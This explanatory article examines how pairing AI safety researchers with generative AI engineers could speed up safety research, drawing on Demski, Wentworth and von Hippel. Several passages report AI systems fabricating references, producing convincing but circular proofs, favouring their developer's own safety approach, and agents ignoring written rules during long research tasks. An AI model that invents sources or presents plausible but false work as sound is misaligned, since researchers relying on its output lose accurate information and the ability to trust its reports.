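# Pairing AI safety researchers with generative AI engineers: organisational designs and their trade-offs

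## What was proposed, and why?

When AI safety researchers are paired with generative AI engineers, the engineers build tools from large language models. The researchers use these tools in their own safety work, test them, and report problems. The proposal dates from 4 April 2024, when Abram Demski published *LLMs for Alignment Research* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical AI safety.

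A safety researcher studies how to make AI systems safe. Some prove theorems about idealised agents, and others train models and measure how they behave. Both are object-level safety work, which means working on a safety problem itself rather than building tools to help others work on one. A generative AI engineer builds, trains or adapts large language models and the software around them. Pairing is any arrangement, whether between two people or two organisations, in which these engineers build tools and safety researchers use, test and correct them. "Alignment", the word in Demski's title, means making an AI system behave as people intend, and much of the field uses it almost interchangeably with technical safety.

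A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that a developer first trains on a very large body of writing to predict text, then trains further to answer questions, write code and use tools. An engineer can adapt a finished model to a particular group of users in three main ways. Prompting means writing instructions and background into the text the model receives, which requires few resources and leaves the model itself unchanged. In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a chosen collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the answer can draw on papers that were rare or absent in the training data. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it a little more on a comparatively small set of examples, and the effect persists in later conversations.

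### The complaint

When Demski used LLMs to program, they often gave him junk, but he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked. In a language or library he knew poorly, this could be faster than writing the code himself. When he took technical safety problems to the same models, he got "garbage". Most of his experience was with versions of Anthropic's Claude that predated Claude 3, which was released in early 2024. He found OpenAI's GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for his purposes.

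He reports that by default the models agreed with whatever he wrote and summarised his points back to him, without offering new insight or useful criticism. When they attempted structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. When he asked for references on a niche topic, they mostly invented them, and the inventions were plausible enough that he often had to search for the papers to find out whether they existed.

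The contrast puzzled him because he saw the two tasks as similar. Both involve turning a description in ordinary language into a formal specification, which is code in programming and a set of axioms in mathematical philosophy. Colleagues suggested that mathematical philosophy has much less training data or is simply harder, and he thought each might be part of the answer. Another difference is apparent from his own account of programming. When code fails to run, a person with only a moderate grasp of the language can notice the fault and ask for a repair, but a bad formalisation of "trust" produces no error message.

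How widely Demski's complaint applies depends on the kind of research he was doing. He worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in agent foundations, the branch of safety research that looks for philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of things like agency, optimisation and decision-making. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* (a profile by a programme that trains new safety researchers), he is best known for *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. His main research programme, which he calls "tiling agents", studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, especially those relevant to safety, and more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. There is little published work in this area for a model to imitate, and no quick way to check an answer. A commenter on the essay pointed out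 that many people who try to improve safety spend much of their time on fairly normal machine learning and mathematics, where the complaint has much less force.

Demski also gives a reason to discount his own comparison. He says in a footnote that LLMs help beginners more than experts, because an expert can already write what the model would write, with fewer errors. He says he may therefore have discovered only that he was better at safety research than at programming. The essay doesn't rule this out, and he acknowledges that he has no systematic experiments to report.

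Theorists who have since described their experience still report something like the same gap, though it has moved. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a forum question posted in March, drew a reply from a theorist whose colleague tries to hand work to LLMs about once a day. They found the models most useful as a better search engine for known facts. The models could occasionally combine a few such facts into a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. Their coding help had improved dramatically within months. Another reply said it was too early to judge the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) is slightly more positive. He finds coding the most straightforward use of LLMs, and says 2026 is probably the year in which some interactions with them became a net help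 to his mathematical understanding, though still a small one. These few personal reports come from people whose work resembles Demski's. They suggest that his complaint was not just a product of early 2024 models or poor prompting, but they are very little evidence about experimental safety research.

### Safety before capabilities

Demski argues that better LLMs make the overall position worse if they speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, but not safety research. This holds even if each model is harmless in itself. He opens the essay with a short story by Gabriel Mukobi in which things go badly for this reason, and says the real situation is already uncomfortably close to it. He proposes making LLMs more useful for safety research than for capabilities research, and treating this as a safety priority in its own right. He means this to apply both to the models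 that companies offer to the public and to whatever AI the leading laboratories use internally.

Some of the people Demski consulted objected that an AI able to do real safety research would also be able to kill everyone. He answers that people with this outlook would have said the same about programming a few years earlier, and he suspects there are ways to help safety research in particular without advancing much else. He also argues that society was already gambling on GPT-4's safety by using it so widely, and that using it carefully for research adds little to that risk, though he says this does not excuse every use.

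One can accept the priority and reject the pairing. After arguing for the priority, Demski says that he has made his main point and that what follows is a personal vision on which he does not want to put too much weight. A sceptic of the pairing might prefer that AI companies train their models on more safety papers, or that grant-makers pay for safety researchers' computing. The case for putting engineers and researchers together also depends on views about what a useful tool would be like, and about what goes wrong when the people building it have no safety research of their own to use it on.

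### Collaborator or servant

Demski thinks both AI companies and their customers lean too far towards autonomy, meaning AI that takes a request, works on it alone and delivers a finished product. He would rather have AI that works as a collaborator. For example, when his brother told Bing's chatbot he was thinking about making a role-playing game, it replied with a sensible, generic list of things to consider. But his brother had a specific idea and hadn't finished explaining it. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game he wanted to make. Demski compares the chatbot to a nervous intern in their first week, who rushes off to write a report at the slightest prompting.

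He gives some reasons for the bias. Training data for autonomy is easier to get, since a developer who wants a system to generate whole pictures needs only finished pictures, while data on how artists revise them is scarcer. Autonomy is also easier to imagine, because the user just presses a button and gets the result. Designing a collaborative tool requires knowing how experts in the field work, which is one argument for having an expert nearby. Finally, autonomy appeals to people who control budgets. His brother's boss looked forward to generating code at the press of a button, but his brother, who worked with the code every day, could see why the results would disappoint.

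The proposal reflects a view of what alignment should mean. Demski reports that some people he talks to have moved towards what they call capabilitarianism, the view that an aligned system is one that increases the agency of the people who use it. The more familiar view is that an aligned system absorbs human values and then acts to fulfil them. He says that a wiki increases its users' agency, while a social media feed built for addictive scrolling reduces it. He grants that capabilitarianism is less clear than the familiar view, but sees fewer ways for it to go wrong.

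Demski was mainly criticising OpenAI, which had announced the goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that would do alignment research itself and that the company could run in very large numbers. He thought this was the wrong end goal because people should stay firmly in the loop. A commenter replied that hardly anyone working on AI research assistants plans to let them run unsupervised; most imagine a researcher explaining an experiment in plain language and an AI helping to implement it quickly. Demski agreed about the plans but still held that automation should not be the stated goal. The two largely agreed on a researcher's day-to-day work, but disagreed on what the tool-builders should aim for, which determines what they build next.

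The industry has since moved in the direction Demski advised against. *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (Raffel, March 2026) describes a growing consensus that LLMs have gone from sometimes useful to often fully autonomous, especially in software engineering. That change is hard to regret for well-specified tasks. But the brother had not yet said what he wanted, so a more capable model would only have delivered the wrong game faster. Much theoretical safety research is similarly underspecified for months at a time.

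### The proposal

Demski proposed that generative AI engineers try to build tools that speed up safety research, while safety researchers test the tools and give feedback. The researchers must also bring their own approach to safety, other than making LLMs useful to safety researchers. He added this condition because the plan would otherwise be circular, with no safety research to speed up.

He imagined the arrangement at three sizes:

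- a single safety researcher working with a single engineer;
- one organisation that has a team of safety researchers and a team of engineers;
- a whole safety-research organisation working with a whole engineering organisation.

He is slightly unsure what they would make. His intuition is that the researcher needs their own project for the tools to accelerate, but he also finds it plausible that most of the benefit would come from tools that help many researchers. He suggests that the end product could be an LLM trained to assist a broad variety of them. Experts would contribute to it and everyone in the field could use it, somewhat like a wiki. He describes it as a more sophisticated version of Stampy, a Discord chatbot that offers curated questions and answers about AI safety. The experts would also curate ways of conversing that suit research. A tool closely tailored to one theorist may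 be of little use to another, so a pair would eventually have to choose whom it was building for.

In replies to comments, Demski ranked the technical work. His first priority was focused training of existing LLMs on feedback from safety researchers, while regularly checking that the gains stayed specific to safety research. His second was better tools for giving that feedback, such as an interface for marking the exact passage that is wrong. His third was connecting LLMs to proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, though he conceded that this looked more like a general advance in capabilities. Another commenter worried that even collaborative tools would help everyone, including capabilities researchers, and Demski agreed that this was a real concern.

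Money limited what a small pair could do. As far as Demski knew in 2024, individuals and small groups could afford to fine-tune a model of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Based on private correspondence, he believed that new knowledge spreads intelligently only through models above roughly 40 billion parameters, which these groups could not afford to fine-tune. He also saw a risk that fine-tuning would have unintended effects. Anthropic had wanted Claude to know some facts about itself, including that the company had trained it by a method called Constitutional AI. In Demski's conversations, Claude then kept presenting Constitutional AI as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised. An assistant for the whole field could pick up a similar bias from a few well-meant corrections, so he wanted tools for finding such side effects.

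The closest thing to a working example was the AI Safety Chatbot, described in the comments, which ran on GPT-3.5 and used retrieval over safety articles, forum posts and papers. One of the people involved expected it to help users explore existing knowledge at first, and possibly to serve as a research assistant later. When asked whether it would be useful to set his own standing instructions for the chatbot, Demski said that he had none he liked yet and that a tool like this should have them built in, perhaps with options for different uses. He then received a link to a private interface where he could select both the instructions and the model. This exchange was a very small example of the collaboration between researchers and engineers that the essay recommends. Another commenter, who was building tools for alignment researchers and had discussed them with Demski at length, appealed for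 safety-minded software engineers to help.

Demski did not test the arrangement. He gave no budget and no rule for choosing among the sizes, and did not say who should employ the engineers or how to measure whether safety research had sped up. His evidence that current tools fell short came from his own use of them. He was also not well placed to run a trial. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he reported that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He was still interested in accelerating safety research with AI, but expected mainly to continue working on agent foundations.

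The feedback Demski wants takes time and close contact, because the researcher has to show where an argument went wrong and the engineer has to learn enough of the research to see why it matters. The more they do this, the more easily the researcher can drift towards problems that the tools handle well, and end up as a tester with no separate view of what would make AI safe. Demski says that his arrangement provides "some distance" between the engineering and the safety work, but he does not say how much distance is enough or how two people who talk every day would keep it.

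## Why pair two people instead of asking one to do both?

Demski's arrangement requires close contact between two people, which would be unnecessary if one person did both jobs. An engineer could learn enough safety research to know what to build, or a researcher could learn to build it. The argument against leaving the job to engineers comes mainly from John Wentworth, a safety researcher writing in March 2023, a year before Demski's proposal. He thinks most people who set out to build AI tools for alignment research have almost no experience of its hard problems, so they don't know what slows the work down. He also thinks people often turn to tool-building to avoid those problems.

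Wentworth compares useful tools to a search engine. He thinks they might double the pace of research on the hard problems, or on an optimistic view multiply it by five or ten. He doubts they can do much more, because a person still has to do most of the important thinking.

### What the builder doesn't know

Wentworth's analogy is a startup that makes tools for bench biologists. He guesses that if none of the founders has done much bench research, their chance of making a really valuable product falls by about a factor of ten even if they run plenty of user studies, and by a factor of a hundred or a thousand if they don't. He offers no data for these figures. Such a company might still make money, for instance by selling to managers who never use the product, so commercial success wouldn't prove him wrong.

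Wentworth's examples of failed tools run from the least informed builder to the most. The first builder wraps an LLM in an interface that produces random ideas, but Wentworth already has plenty of those. A better programming environment is welcome, but he spends little of his time coding. A theorem prover can show that a definition won't support the result he wants, but not how close he is. The last builder has identified what Wentworth considers the real bottleneck, operationalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a mathematical definition or a measurable quantity. This builder fine-tunes a model on examples of operationalisation, but Wentworth finds the examples all ad hoc, because whoever chose them couldn't tell a robust definition from a convenient one. User interviews would probably not have exposed the fault, because the missing quality is hard to put into words.

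Other researchers disputed some of these verdicts. One commenter argued that random suggestions can be useful because people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started in. The commenter also thought that good examples of operationalisation might require only a grasp of the philosophy of mathematics, and wanted a tool that points researchers to existing mathematics they don't know about. They said one group of theorists had derived a lot of mathematics from scratch before learning that it already existed. Because people in the same small field disagree about what slows them down, a builder who asks several of them will get different answers. Wentworth recommends choosing one person, or a handful, and trying to make them much more productive.

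### An adviser is a poor substitute

Wentworth thinks an engineer without research experience can sometimes succeed by finding a cofounder who has it. The expert has to be a full cofounder, because he considers an adviser who gives the project a little time a poor substitute. In 2023 he estimated that the people with more than a couple of years' experience of the hard central problems numbered in the low dozens at most, so few engineers are likely to find such a cofounder.

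This is awkward for Demski's proposal, under which the researcher keeps a separate safety programme. A researcher who tries a new version once a month and sends back comments is an adviser in Wentworth's sense, and if he is right, the tool won't meet researchers' needs. But a researcher who spends as much time on the tool as a cofounder would has little left for the research it is supposed to speed up.

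A pair can ease the conflict if the engineer learns by watching the researcher's ordinary work. For a first tool, Wentworth suggests displaying on a screen what strong researchers track in their heads, such as a concrete example while they work through some mathematics, or what a reader will believe at each point in a draft. Observers can't see these habits, but he finds that experts can often explain them when asked. An engineer in the room can ask while the researcher is using the habit, which takes less of the researcher's time than a separate design project would.

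One commenter thought Wentworth had exaggerated the effect of inexperience and estimated that it reduces the chance of success by 30 to 80 per cent. Suppose a team with an expert has a 10 per cent chance of success. Without the expert, the chance would be 1 per cent by Wentworth's guess and 2 to 7 per cent by the commenter's. Even a drop from 10 to 7 per cent is a reason to want the researcher involved.

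The commenter's other point is a stronger objection to pairing. Many of the tools that have helped researchers, such as spreadsheets, statistics packages, literature search and code assistants, are general-purpose, and their makers can't have known every field that uses them. The commenter guessed that mathematical software and Google Scholar had each made research perhaps 1.3 to 2 times as productive, and couldn't name a product that had tripled productivity, but admitted to listing only products that came to mind. Still, if general tools provide most of the benefit that any tool can, a dedicated engineer can add little.

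Jacques Thibodeau, later of Coordinal Research, proposed a way for one person to do both jobs. He had already released a dataset of alignment texts and surveyed researchers about the tools they wanted. He largely accepted Wentworth's criticism and had taken six months away from tool-building to do safety research at MATS, though he thought six months was too short. He planned to keep doing research, build tools for whatever slowed him down, and check whether they helped. Each tool would have at least one user, himself. He was aiming for at least a tenfold speed-up or specific breakthroughs, but said he didn't know when he should give up.

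Someone who alternates between research and engineering doesn't have to hand over knowledge, but each kind of work takes time from the other. Thibodeau already expected to direct software engineers who could build what he had in mind. Around the start of 2025, he wrote in a comment on *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay about how safety organisations should prepare for automated research, that he was looking for a chief technology officer to build a startup with him. This is only one career, but he had planned to combine the jobs and still looked for a technical partner.

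### Why a written specification falls short

Older research on innovation supports Wentworth's doubts about user studies. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, Eric von Hippel (1994) defines the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to transfer it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends partly on the recipient. An engineer who has studied agent foundations can understand a theorist's complaint more easily than one who hasn't.

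Some knowledge is sticky, or hard to transfer, because its owner can't state it. Swimmers keep some air in their lungs when they breathe out, usually without knowing it. Other knowledge is easy to state, but nobody knows in advance that it matters. A scientist quoted by von Hippel imagined failing to copy a gravity-wave detector because nobody thought to mention that the technician always weighed down certain parts with a copy of *Physical Review* when gluing them.

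Tyre and von Hippel found the same difficulty when they examined 27 failures in factory machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers travelled between their laboratory and the factory about twice for each problem, and sometimes seven times. Each fact they needed was easy to carry back, but they could find out which facts they needed only by working on the machine in the factory. Sending the laboratory everything that might be relevant would have meant describing the whole factory.

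Software developers once tried to avoid these trips with a written specification. They agreed on a document with the users, then worked alone for six months to more than two years, and often delivered something the customer didn't want. Rapid prototyping replaces the document with a rough working version that users get within weeks and try on their own data. Von Hippel (1995), in *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design*, adds that users' needs often change quickly as they learn, so even an accurate specification can go out of date. This is probably a bigger difficulty for safety researchers who are still working out what their problem is than for most users.

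All this favours close contact over a written order, but it doesn't settle who should do the building. Von Hippel observes that when repeated exchanges cost too much, firms sometimes divide the task so that each side needs only its own knowledge. Chip manufacturers used to make expensive prototypes from a customer's description and revise them after tests. Later they put their production knowledge into software that customers used to design the circuits themselves. This worked because customers all needed the same production knowledge, even though their applications differed. In a later paper, *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel weighs this reason for letting users design against the skill that specialists gain by repeatedly solving the same type of problem.

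A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software on request, packages programming knowledge in much the same way. Von Hippel's account helps explain why an engineer needs the researcher, but it also suggests that a researcher with a coding agent may stop needing the engineer.

### Where the time goes

The value of a tool depends on how much of the work it helps with. Wentworth says coding an experiment takes hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months. The numbers below are for a hypothetical researcher who spends 27 days choosing an experiment and 3 days coding it.

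| Change | Choosing (days) | Coding (days) | Total (days) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 27 | 3 | 30 | 1.0 times |
| Coding ten times faster | 27 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 1.1 times |
| Choosing twice as fast | 13.5 | 3 | 16.5 | 1.8 times |
| Both | 13.5 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 2.2 times |

Even instant coding would leave 27 days of work. In general, if coding takes up a share *p* of the total time and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at one tenth, the speedup can't exceed about 1.11, however fast the tool makes coding.

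If a researcher instead spends 3 days choosing and 27 coding, the same tenfold improvement in coding cuts the total to 5.7 days, making the work 5.3 times faster. The two improvements are equally valuable when coding takes about 36 per cent of the time, or nearly 11 days in 30. Coding could well take a larger share than that in much experimental safety research, but it takes a far smaller share in Wentworth's kind of theory.

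Pairing also takes up the researcher's time. Suppose working with the engineer takes one day in five, so the original 30 days of research take 37.5 calendar days. If the tool speeds up only coding, the 27.3 days become about 34, which is longer than the 30 days needed without an engineer. If it halves the time spent choosing, the 16.5 days become about 21, still well under 30. So pairing slows a theorist down if it only makes coding faster, for as long as the collaboration takes that much time.

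A quick trial can help a researcher choose, although the table treats choosing and coding as separate. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to test an idea by building something crude or asking a student to run a short experiment. He now gets a first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time. If such trials cut choosing from 27 days to 18, and coding also became ten times faster, the illustrative total would be 18.3 days, a 1.6-fold gain. But he was describing research questions in general, not safety work. Trials also help only when an experiment can inform the question, which may not be the case when choosing between two definitions of trust.

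Some people writing about research automation in 2026 also think judgement is the bottleneck. David Demitri Africa argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, while people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which matter. He says AI can suggest formalisations but can't yet replace human judgement about whether one captures the right concern, and in March he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. A forum commenter who had tried agents on this sort of research said the agent often failed to grasp why an experiment mattered, and the commenter had to keep explaining that its proposed test wouldn't prove the point.

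There is evidence on the other side for problems that researchers already understand well. Anthropic set AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and scored their methods on safety benchmarks. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, and the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. A benchmark makes it easy to choose between ideas, because agents can try many and keep the ones that score well. Wentworth is concerned with problems that have no trustworthy score, and these results don't show that agents can manage without a researcher on those problems.

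### What coding agents change

In early 2024 a researcher who was a weak programmer needed help to build anything substantial, but that is much less true now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. People who knew more about the subject of the task succeeded more often, and Claude did more work for each instruction they gave. In a typical session the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

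This suggests that the researcher should give the instructions. But Anthropic counted a session as successful if the person accomplished what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests, so a tool that worked perfectly but addressed the wrong bottleneck would count. People in different occupations may also attempt tasks of different difficulty, and success within a session doesn't show whether the software still works six months later.

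Durability hardly matters in code for a short project. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to let LLMs do all the coding in a 30-hour project, because there isn't time to learn to do it themselves. A tool that a researcher will rely on for a year takes more work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes vaibify, open-source software for scientists who analyse data, which agents wrote entirely, but only with thousands of prompts. A researcher who has to write that many prompts and judge the results alone has less time for research.

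Engineering experience also seems to matter more when people work with agents. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in late 2025, and concluded that senior engineers use coding agents far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. These are impressions from interviews, and they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that occupation makes little difference. Both could be right if bad design does little harm in a single session but a great deal over a year of additions. In that case, a safety researcher with no engineering background is likely to make the same mistakes as a junior engineer, despite knowing exactly what the tool is for.

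*Building AI Research Fleets* predicts that the researcher's job will change too. It compares research automation to the assembly line, which split the craftsman's work into specialised tasks instead of building a mechanical craftsman. It describes groups of specialised agents that search the literature, run experiments and analyse results, reporting progress to the researcher and asking for guidance. Every researcher becomes a kind of middle manager. A commenter objected that "fleet" assumes a particular design, when much automation in other fields consists of ordinary scripts, plug-ins and helpers. Under either approach, someone has to maintain the software around the models, and managing agents is a different skill from choosing a good definition.

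### What a human engineer still adds

Scientists have had to decide for decades whether to write their own software. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities, of whom 56 per cent developed software, a fifth of them without any training in it. Research software engineers, whose job is to build and maintain such software, follow more conventional practices, although even they don't always test and review their code. *LLMoxie* (Setiawan, Tambay and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the two professions. Scientists lead in defining the research problem and later in handing the finished software to a community. Engineers handle the specification, development, testing and release in between. The paper presents this division as a model of how such projects run and doesn't test whether it improves them. Coding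 agents now do part of the engineers' work.

The engineer's remaining work in a safety pair is mostly tasks other than writing code. Fine-tuning a model on a researcher's corrections, which Demski ranked first, involves preparing the data, running the training and looking for side effects. An agent can write the training script, but somebody has to notice if the new model recommends the same idea for every problem. Evaluation needs both people. A commenter on *Building AI Research Fleets* suggested that humans write the specifications and tests while LLMs write the main code. For a safety tool, only the researcher can say what a good answer looks like, and an engineer can turn those judgements into tests that rerun whenever the underlying model changes.

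Infrastructure is the other large job. *Automating AI Safety* (2025) proposes ready-made environments in which a researcher or an agent can try an idea without first designing a complicated test set-up. It also describes how to write a guide that teaches agents to use a software package. One agent works with the package and records what it learns, and the guide is then tested by giving a new agent only the guide and a task. One developer argues that toolmakers should now put less effort into visual interfaces and more into documentation and interfaces that LLMs can call directly. The developer prefers documentation written by people, because LLMs make factual errors and fail to emphasise the right uses.

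None of this clearly requires one engineer for each researcher. *Building AI Research Fleets* notes that leading AI companies have infrastructure teams that support all projects and research engineers who work across several. It advises safety organisations to make one person responsible for automation. Hiring seems to be moving away from people who mainly carry out someone else's plan. The organisations that spoke to MATS expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and Africa thinks the field should stop funding implementation capacity altogether. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, also covers why demand is beginning to shift away from "Iterators", researchers who develop an existing agenda through experiments.

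The cheapest kind of pair, a senior researcher with a junior engineer who writes code to order, therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2024. A senior engineer has more to offer but costs more, and a single theorist may not have enough work for them. Several researchers could share the engineer, but an engineer who sees each of them for only an afternoon every two weeks will miss most of what the researchers don't think to mention.

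## How do safety researchers test the tools and correct them?

An engineer may watch a tool fail and not see what went wrong. A circular proof can look as tidy as a sound one, and often only the researcher can point to the bad step. The engineer then has to change the tool so that it avoids the fault, and both have to check that the change hasn't made previously good answers worse.

### From a fault to a correction

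Demski sketched an interface for this in *LLMs for Alignment Research*. Suppose a theorist wants to show that an agent keeps some property when it rewrites its own code, and asks the tool to prove a lemma. The proof reads well, but its fourth step relies on the lemma itself. With Demski's interface, the correction would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher highlights the fourth step while doing ordinary work.
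2. A box opens with several corrections drafted by the model. The researcher picks one or types another, such as "this step assumes the lemma".
3. The model drafts amendments to its constitution (the written rules that guide its answers) that would catch the same fault next time. The researcher chooses one or writes a different one.
4. The system generates examples of what the amendment would do to other answers, and looks for effects that nobody wanted.
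5. The researcher revises the amendment until the examples look right, then accepts it.

Demski offered this as a simple sketch of such a tool and had no working version. The preview in step 4 matters because a correction to one proof becomes a rule for all of them, and the person writing it can't foresee every case. But the model that missed the circular step also produces the preview's examples, so it may miss the cases where the new rule does harm, a weakness Demski doesn't discuss. An engineer can reduce this risk by adding real answers from the researcher's earlier work to the preview.

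Most chatbots let users give feedback only through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Demski considers far too limited. If three references in a list of ten are invented, a thumbs-down doesn't identify the three or supply the right ones. He also dislikes that the buttons treat the model as something that learns to please its users, because he wants users to steer it. He thinks an invented reference is a plausible guess by a system that has learned what people tend to write, so the remedy is to supply the missing fact and have the system remember it. He wants users to be able to correct working habits, such as answer length, in the same way.

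The researcher should also record whether the fault is in how the tool writes or in the accuracy of what it reports. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a forum post on how badly LLM agents communicate with their users, separates articulacy, the ability to write precisely and readably, from truthfulness, the tendency to report accurately what the model found. A rule about shorter sentences may make an experiment report readable, but it won't stop the report from claiming too much.

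Some faults come from the way a person uses the tool. When a commenter asked Demski for his prompt, he replied that he usually wrote many pages about whatever interested him, pressing enter now and then and skimming or ignoring the replies because they were bad. Another commenter had never succeeded with long conversations, but got good results by asking one question, then rephrasing it and running it again several times. An engineer can check whether the prompting is at fault by giving the model the same problem both ways, which is much cheaper than retraining it.

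### Where to keep a correction

Demski notes that a tool can retain feedback through the prompt or through fine-tuning, and that the two methods have different trade-offs. A third option is a retrieval database, like the one behind the AI Safety Chatbot. Demski gives no measurements, so the comparison below is based mostly on how the methods work.

| Method | Cost | Persistence | Unintended effects |
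|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few minutes of writing, plus a small charge each time the model reads the rule | Lasts until someone deletes the rule, but the model may neglect it in a long task | The model may apply the rule too widely; deleting it removes the effect |
| Retrieval database | Setting up and maintaining the search; each new entry is cheap | Lasts until someone removes the entry, but helps only when the search finds it | A wrong or outdated entry can mislead an answer; the engineer can usually trace it |
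| Fine-tuning | Preparing examples, training the model and testing it again | Stays in that version of the model; the engineer must repeat the training for a new one | May change answers on other subjects, and the cause is hard to trace |

A missing reference belongs in the database, and a rule about circular proofs can go in the prompt first. Fine-tuning makes more sense for behaviour that is hard to state as a rule, such as when to ask a question instead of giving advice. One commenter on Demski's essay was collecting material for fine-tuning and was considering taking a voice recorder on walks with friends to capture their questions and the answers that cleared things up.

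There is some evidence that AI agents stop following rules in the prompt as a task goes on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents written instructions for research projects lasting several days. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, but did not follow them. Both finished papers also exceeded the page limit. The researchers think the agents lost track of instructions when the software condensed their long working history. A pair that keeps its corrections in the prompt should therefore test them late in a long task as well as at the start.

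Fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because a correction can spread too far. Demski's main example is Claude's habit of recommending Constitutional AI for every alignment problem. He found that Claude clearly understood that Constitutional AI was an idea about alignment, but that its arguments might be incoherent. Claude also tended to defend Anthropic's experimental style of safety research. In one conversation it argued strongly for understanding neural networks "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches, which is a drawback in an assistant for a theorist.

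A commenter thought the training method was bound to produce this enthusiasm, and Demski replied that Anthropic still hadn't intended it. Demski wasn't sure whether Claude had picked up the human habit of defending one's own background, or had just learned that people who explain something in depth usually like it. His evidence is a set of conversations, and he had no model without the training to compare Claude with, so the cause remains a guess. A test that asked only how Anthropic trained Claude could have missed the bias, because Claude would have answered those questions well. The bias appeared only when Demski asked about other alignment problems.

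### A worked example

Suppose the theorist and the engineer have written a rule to catch proofs that assume their conclusion. They try it on 50 proofs that the theorist has already checked by hand, 10 of them circular and 40 sound. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The rule flags 9 of the 10 circular proofs and 6 of the 40 sound ones, so 9 of its 15 flags, or 60 per cent, are right.

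Whether this is good enough depends on how the theorist uses the flags. A theorist who reads only the flagged proofs checks 15 instead of 50 but misses one circular proof, and a month's work might depend on that proof. The theorist might sensibly keep reading every proof and use the flags to decide which to read most closely. The 60 per cent figure also depends on how common circular proofs are. If a better model produced only 10 circular proofs in every 200, the same rule would flag 9 of them along with 28 or 29 sound ones, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

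The theorist next reads the six sound proofs that the rule flagged. Suppose four use induction, which assumes a claim for one number to prove it for the next, and two use contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the claim. Both methods are legitimate, but the rule treated their assumptions as the conclusion, so the theorist rewrites it to exempt them. The circular proof that the rule missed is harder to deal with, because the conclusion is hidden in a definition. The theorist marks the definition and leaves that fault for later.

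Meanwhile the engineer saves the 50 proofs and the theorist's verdicts as a permanent test, and runs the new rule on them. It now flags 9 circular proofs and 1 sound one. Because the pair wrote the rule with these proofs in front of them, this result may overstate how well it works on others. So the engineer collects 50 fresh proofs, with the same proportion of circular ones, and the theorist checks them without seeing the flags. The rule catches 8 of the 10 circular proofs and wrongly flags 3 sound ones, so 8 of its 11 flags are right, or 73 per cent. This second result is more reliable but still imprecise, because ten circular proofs is a small sample. Even a score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100.

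The engineer also runs the tool on unrelated work to check whether the rule has made it avoid assumptions altogether. If it has, the engineer can move the rule from the general prompt to a separate check that runs only on proofs. The theorist has to supply new proofs whenever the underlying model changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the old proofs don't contain.

### Why satisfaction is a weak test

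All of this depends on the theorist's verdicts being right, and judging correctly gets harder as models improve. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (February 2025) described asking models for proofs and getting ones that looked plausible until he found a step that assumed what he wanted to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better in that its proofs were more convincing and he took longer to find the holes. A researcher who rated these tools by first impressions would have recorded steady progress even as errors took longer to catch.

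He had also stopped reading the output because it had been worse than useless. A researcher who does this is no longer testing the tool, and the engineer may not find out unless the tool records which answers the researcher opened.

A commenter objected that a model which produces convincing rubbish is simply a weak model, so there is no separate problem to solve. Demski answered that current training draws out convincing answers faster than true ones, and he expected this to continue. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. He thinks later tools will impress people for days or weeks before they notice the faults. The researcher in a pair can guard against this by judging an answer again a month later, when other work depends on it.

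Researchers can check proofs more rigorously by asking the model for a version that a computer can verify. Demski suggested this when a colleague predicted that the errors in AI proofs would soon be too subtle for him to find without a team of mathematicians. He said he could count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce such a version. The models he tested are now old, and this check is more practical with better ones. But it only shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the definitions are good.

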